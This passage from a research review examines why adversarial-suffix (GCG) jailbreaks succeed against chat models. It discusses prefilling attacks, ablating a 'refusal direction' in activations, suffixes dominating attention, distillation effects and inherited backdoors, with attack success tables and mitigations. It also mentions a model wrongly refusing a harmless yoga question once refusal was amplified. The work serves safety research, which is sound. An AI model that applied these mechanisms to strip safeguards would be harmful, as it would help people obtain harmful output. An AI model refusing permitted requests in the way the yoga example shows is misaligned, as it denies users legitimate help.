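A suffix that transfers from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 may reveal a common weakness, but it doesn't show that Vicuna got the weakness from its teacher. Transfer success also doesn't measure how easily GCG would break GPT-3.5 if run directly on it. OpenAI never released GPT-3.5's weights, so outsiders can't compare Vicuna's white-box score with its teacher's.

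GCG broke the student trained on Llama-2-chat's answers far more quickly than it broke Llama-2-chat, so the student's vulnerability can't have come from a teacher that was easy to attack.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) argues that distillation can magnify a teacher's small flaws. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and training on its safe answers left the students with more noticeable safety failures. But the paper also suggests that distillation erased some of the students' earlier safety training, which could have made them less safe even with a perfect teacher.

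Other evidence supports forgetting as a cause. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the choice of prompt template could worsen this effect. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may differ in size under full fine-tuning. But forgetting can't explain Vicuna or Zephyr, because both started from base models that had no safety training to lose.

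*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tests whether a planted backdoor, a secret trigger in the prompt that makes a model misbehave, passes from teacher to student. Students could learn a trigger at the end of a prompt from 150 examples without a teacher's help, but they needed that help to learn to respond selectively to a trigger in the middle of the text. The paper concludes that a student's backdoor can't be inferred from its teacher's, or the reverse. GCG suffixes exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, so the result may not carry over to them.

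The paper recommends training a second student on the same data without the teacher, to separate the teacher's effect from that of the data. A similar test for Vicuna would keep its base model and the ShareGPT users' prompts but replace ChatGPT's answers with those of several other chat models, training one version per model. If GCG succeeded about equally often against every version, the choice of teacher would matter little. If the success rates differed, the researcher would still have to check how many refusals each teacher had supplied, because changing the teacher also changes the safety data.

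## What a suffix changes inside the model

Several teams have examined what happens inside chat models during a suffix attack and offer three explanations for why it works: safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, suffixes suppress an internal signal that leads to refusal, and suffixes outweigh the influence of the harmful request just before the answer begins. All three could be true. None of the suffix experiments behind them compared SFT and RLHF versions of the same model, so they explain how the attack works better than why Vicuna and Llama-2-chat differ in their resistance to it.

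### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the 7B chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Beginning with a refusal like this is nearly enough to stop a model from answering harmfully. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who refuse a request rarely go on to fulfill it, so a base model tends to continue the refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

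To check whether training had done this, the team took one harmful answer to each request, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in the answer, they gave the base and chat models the same preceding text and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_chat(v) log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the chat model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

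To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model can only refuse or comply. At the first token, the chat model refuses with probability 0.999 and the base model with probability 0.2, so the divergence between them is 1.6. After nine tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model turns back to a refusal with probability 0.1 and the base model with probability 0.02, and the divergence is only 0.08. Real measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

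The divergence reflects everything that chat training changed, not just safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern outside safety, so chat training in general may concentrate the divergence in early tokens.

This pattern helps explain why GCG works. Its loss targets the opening of the answer, which is the part that safety training changed most. The team also tested the idea without a suffix by forcing Llama-2-chat to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer. This attack, called prefilling, succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens and 57.0% with 40.

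Even after 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-chat failed to produce a clearly harmful answer 43% of the time. Some of those answers may have been weak attempts, since only the judge's top score counted as a success. But the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-chat often writes GCG's target string and then doesn't provide what was requested. Its safety training seems to affect mainly the opening of a response, but also some of what follows.

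### Why SFT and preference training can both stay shallow

Qi and colleagues argue that neither SFT nor RLHF does much to train a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for SFT have no reason to write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In RLHF, the chat model learns only from its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces harmful openings, so training has almost none to correct.

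In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO has less effect on later tokens, even though its data include whole rejected answers. A model gives each token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If a token has probability p, changing its score changes its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Later tokens are easier to predict from what came before, so they tend to have higher probabilities and training changes them less. The team derives this result for both the SFT and DPO losses.

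The effect is probably weaker in practice. When Lyu and colleagues measured the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability p of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so the rate, 1 − p, was still around 0.5 rather than near zero. Their gradient bound also applies to the start of training. As DPO makes the later tokens of a rejected answer less likely, 1 − p grows, so DPO could eventually affect later tokens than SFT does.

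How far into an answer DPO suppresses unsafe text also depends on how the developer uses it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers in three models. Introducing the training data in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

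If the first explanation is right, training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer should make it more robust to suffix attacks, whether the developer uses fine-tuning or preference training. The choice between those methods should not by itself affect robustness.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tested this prediction by fine-tuning Llama-2-chat 7B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. Otherwise, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to switch from answering to refusing. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's answers to preserve its general behavior.

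This training made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens and made both attacks succeed less often. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original Llama-2-chat 7B | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

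The cost was small. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers that a judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The GCG figures are for universal suffixes, each optimized on 50 requests for 500 steps. The team ran the search ten times per model and averaged the three best runs, so the rates are higher than a typical run would achieve, but they are still comparable with each other.

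Recovery training cut the success of 40-token prefilling by 92%, but cut GCG's success by only 50% on HEx-PHI and 71% on AdvBench. If suffixes worked only by producing a compliant opening, we would expect the reductions to be more similar. Part of the improvement may also come from training on extra refusals rather than from practice in recovering. A second model trained on the same 256 requests, without harmful openings, would separate the two effects.

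A small amount of SFT made Llama-2-chat considerably more robust, even though it had already been through RLHF. This is further evidence that the content of the training data can matter more than the training method.

Sel and colleagues' deletion training, described earlier, also teaches recovery, but the large drops in GCG success they report may be weaker evidence than they appear. The success rates they give before training are identical to the two in this table, although they used versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. A match on both benchmarks is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they took the rates from the earlier paper, their before and after rates come from different models.

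Qi and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning loss so that refusals would survive later training. Their loss limits how far further fine-tuning can move a model's predictions, with much tighter limits on the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of harmful requests with the standard loss and 4.6% with the new one. When the team applied the looser limit to every token, the rate was 86.2%, so the improvement depended on the tighter limits for early tokens. They tested the loss against fine-tuning on harmful and ordinary data, but not against GCG.

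### A direction for refusal

The second explanation concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

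r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

The result, r, is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The team calculated an r for every layer and each template token between the user's message and the answer. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation examples and called it the refusal direction. An activation expresses this direction strongly if it points largely the same way as r.

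The team tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the refusal direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix that worked on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions without a suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length, and measured how strongly the last token before the answer expressed the refusal direction. Expression was high without a suffix and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

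The team traced this drop to attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction. With the suffix present, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

The result is clear, but it comes from one suffix on one model, and Arditi and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. They also cite earlier research in which suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible if recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports that a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

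A single direction may also be too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them to a model's activations had similar effects. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) conclude in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that refusal in Llama-2-chat 7B is spread across many layers and positions.

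### Whether the refusal direction differs by training method

Using Meade and colleagues' labels for training methods, Arditi and colleagues classed six of their 13 models (Qwen and Yi) as fine-tuned and the other seven (Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) as preference-trained. They found a refusal direction in every model, so having one doesn't distinguish the two groups. The groups could still differ in how strongly they express the direction or how easily a suffix suppresses it, but an experiment on one fine-tuned model can't show whether they do.

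Another of their tests did find a difference between a fine-tuned family, Qwen Chat, and a preference-trained one, Llama-2-chat. They removed the refusal direction from both and gave the models 159 of HarmBench's standard requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives the success rates in percent, alongside the HarmBench rates for GCG.

| Model | GCG | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
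|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen Chat 7B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen Chat 14B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen Chat 72B | – | 78.0 | 79.2 |

After the team removed the direction, Llama-2-chat 7B still resisted most requests with Meta's safety message in place, but was about as compliant as Qwen 7B without it. Something besides this direction must therefore support refusal when the message is present. The message's wording may not be the whole reason, because further tests suggested that the two model families respond differently to system prompts in general. The families also differ in base model and training data, so we can't attribute the contrast to preference training.

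The result matters for the gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna because HarmBench tests each model with its default system prompt, as Arditi and colleagues point out. Of the two, only Llama-2-chat has a safety message by default, so some of the 55-point gap under GCG may come from the prompt. Running GCG on Llama-2-chat without the message, or on Vicuna with it, would show how much of the gap the message explains.

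### How suffixes crowd out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues provide the third explanation and much more evidence about suffixes themselves. They studied the last tokens of the chat template, which come between the suffix and the answer. They worked mostly with Gemma2-2B-it and also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A suffix can influence later tokens only through attention. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens made almost every attack fail, while blocking attention from the suffix to the compliant opening of the answer only occasionally had an effect.

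A suffix must do more than make the model begin with "Sure". If the template tokens carried only that instruction, supplying the compliant opening should have been enough for the attacks to succeed. But when the team supplied it themselves and blocked the route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. Adding a suffix also made prefilling attacks more successful. The suffix's additional effect may be why recovery training worked less well against GCG than against prefilling.

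The team then ran the experiment in reverse. For 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same instruction, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another reason to think these template tokens are important. Inserting them into a partly written answer produced activations that separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than the activations at the answer's own tokens did, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its activations clearly distinguish it from a harmless one.

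### Measuring dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues needed a way to measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. At each layer, the attention output there is a sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. If Y is the total and Y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

dominance = (Y_S · Y) ÷ (Y · Y)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the total is (4, 0), with (3, 1) from the suffix, (0.4, −1) from the harmful instruction and (0.6, 0) from the template. Their scores are then 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15. The scores for all parts of the prompt always add to 1.

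The team compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text, including random words, instructions about style and a handwritten jailbreak. Across the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any of the others. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of it and the instruction's contribution almost vanished, which the team calls hijacking.

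Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the team compared average dominance with universality, the share of harmful instructions on which a suffix succeeded. At layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Qwen2.5, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62. The relationship held even when the team measured dominance only in failed attacks, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

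A plausible reason is that the content of the request matters less if the suffix drowns it out. But the correlations are moderate, so other properties of the suffix must matter too.

### What the mitigation achieved

If suffixes work by dominating the template tokens, weakening the suffixes' influence on those tokens should stop the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this without retraining the models. They ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score, then reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their normal size. This doesn't require knowing which part of the message is a suffix.

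They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded at the start. The table shows attack success rates and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all in percent.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 60.0 | 9.3 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.0 | 16.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
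| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.0 | 23.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

Reducing a small number of contributions stopped most attacks and barely affected the models' abilities, which is good evidence that dominance helps cause the attack's success. It is weaker evidence of a lasting defence, because the suffixes came from searches on the unprotected models, and a new search against the protected ones might find suffixes that work differently. Anyone who downloads an open model can also leave the protection out.

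The third explanation doesn't predict a difference between training methods either. Every chat model has template tokens, and attention works the same way after SFT as after RLHF. Models differ in how widely suffixes work. Suffixes optimized on a single request succeeded, on average, on 35.1% of harmful instructions for Qwen2.5, 11.2% for Gemma2 and 2.1% for Llama-3.1. But these models come from three developers and differ in size, base model and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method.

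### Comparing training methods inside one model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, came closer to the comparison we need. They examined the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT-only version, and Meta's final chat model. The refusal directions differed across the three, while the directions for whether a statement is true were similar. Refusal therefore seems to depend more on post-training than truthfulness does.

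The SFT version came from the Tulu 3 project and the final model from Meta, so the two models differed in data as well as training stages. The study also compared only directions and didn't compare the effects of suffixes. It can't show whether preference training makes a refusal direction harder to suppress.

Other work suggests that preference training may leave much of the underlying model intact. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) cites research in which DPO taught a model to bypass the activations linked to toxic text. Du and colleagues add that the components promoting such text were still there. If safety training generally works this way, a suffix only has to disable the bypass, and the training method may matter less than how many kinds of prompt trigger the bypass.

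Vicuna v1.5 7B and Llama-2-chat 7B would suit a direct test because they started from the same weights. With the same requests and system prompt, a researcher could measure how quickly each model's divergence from Llama 2 fades, how far a suffix suppresses its refusal direction, and how dominant a suffix must be before the model complies. A large difference in any of these would help explain the gap, but showing whether the training method caused it would require matched SFT and RLHF versions trained on the same safety data.
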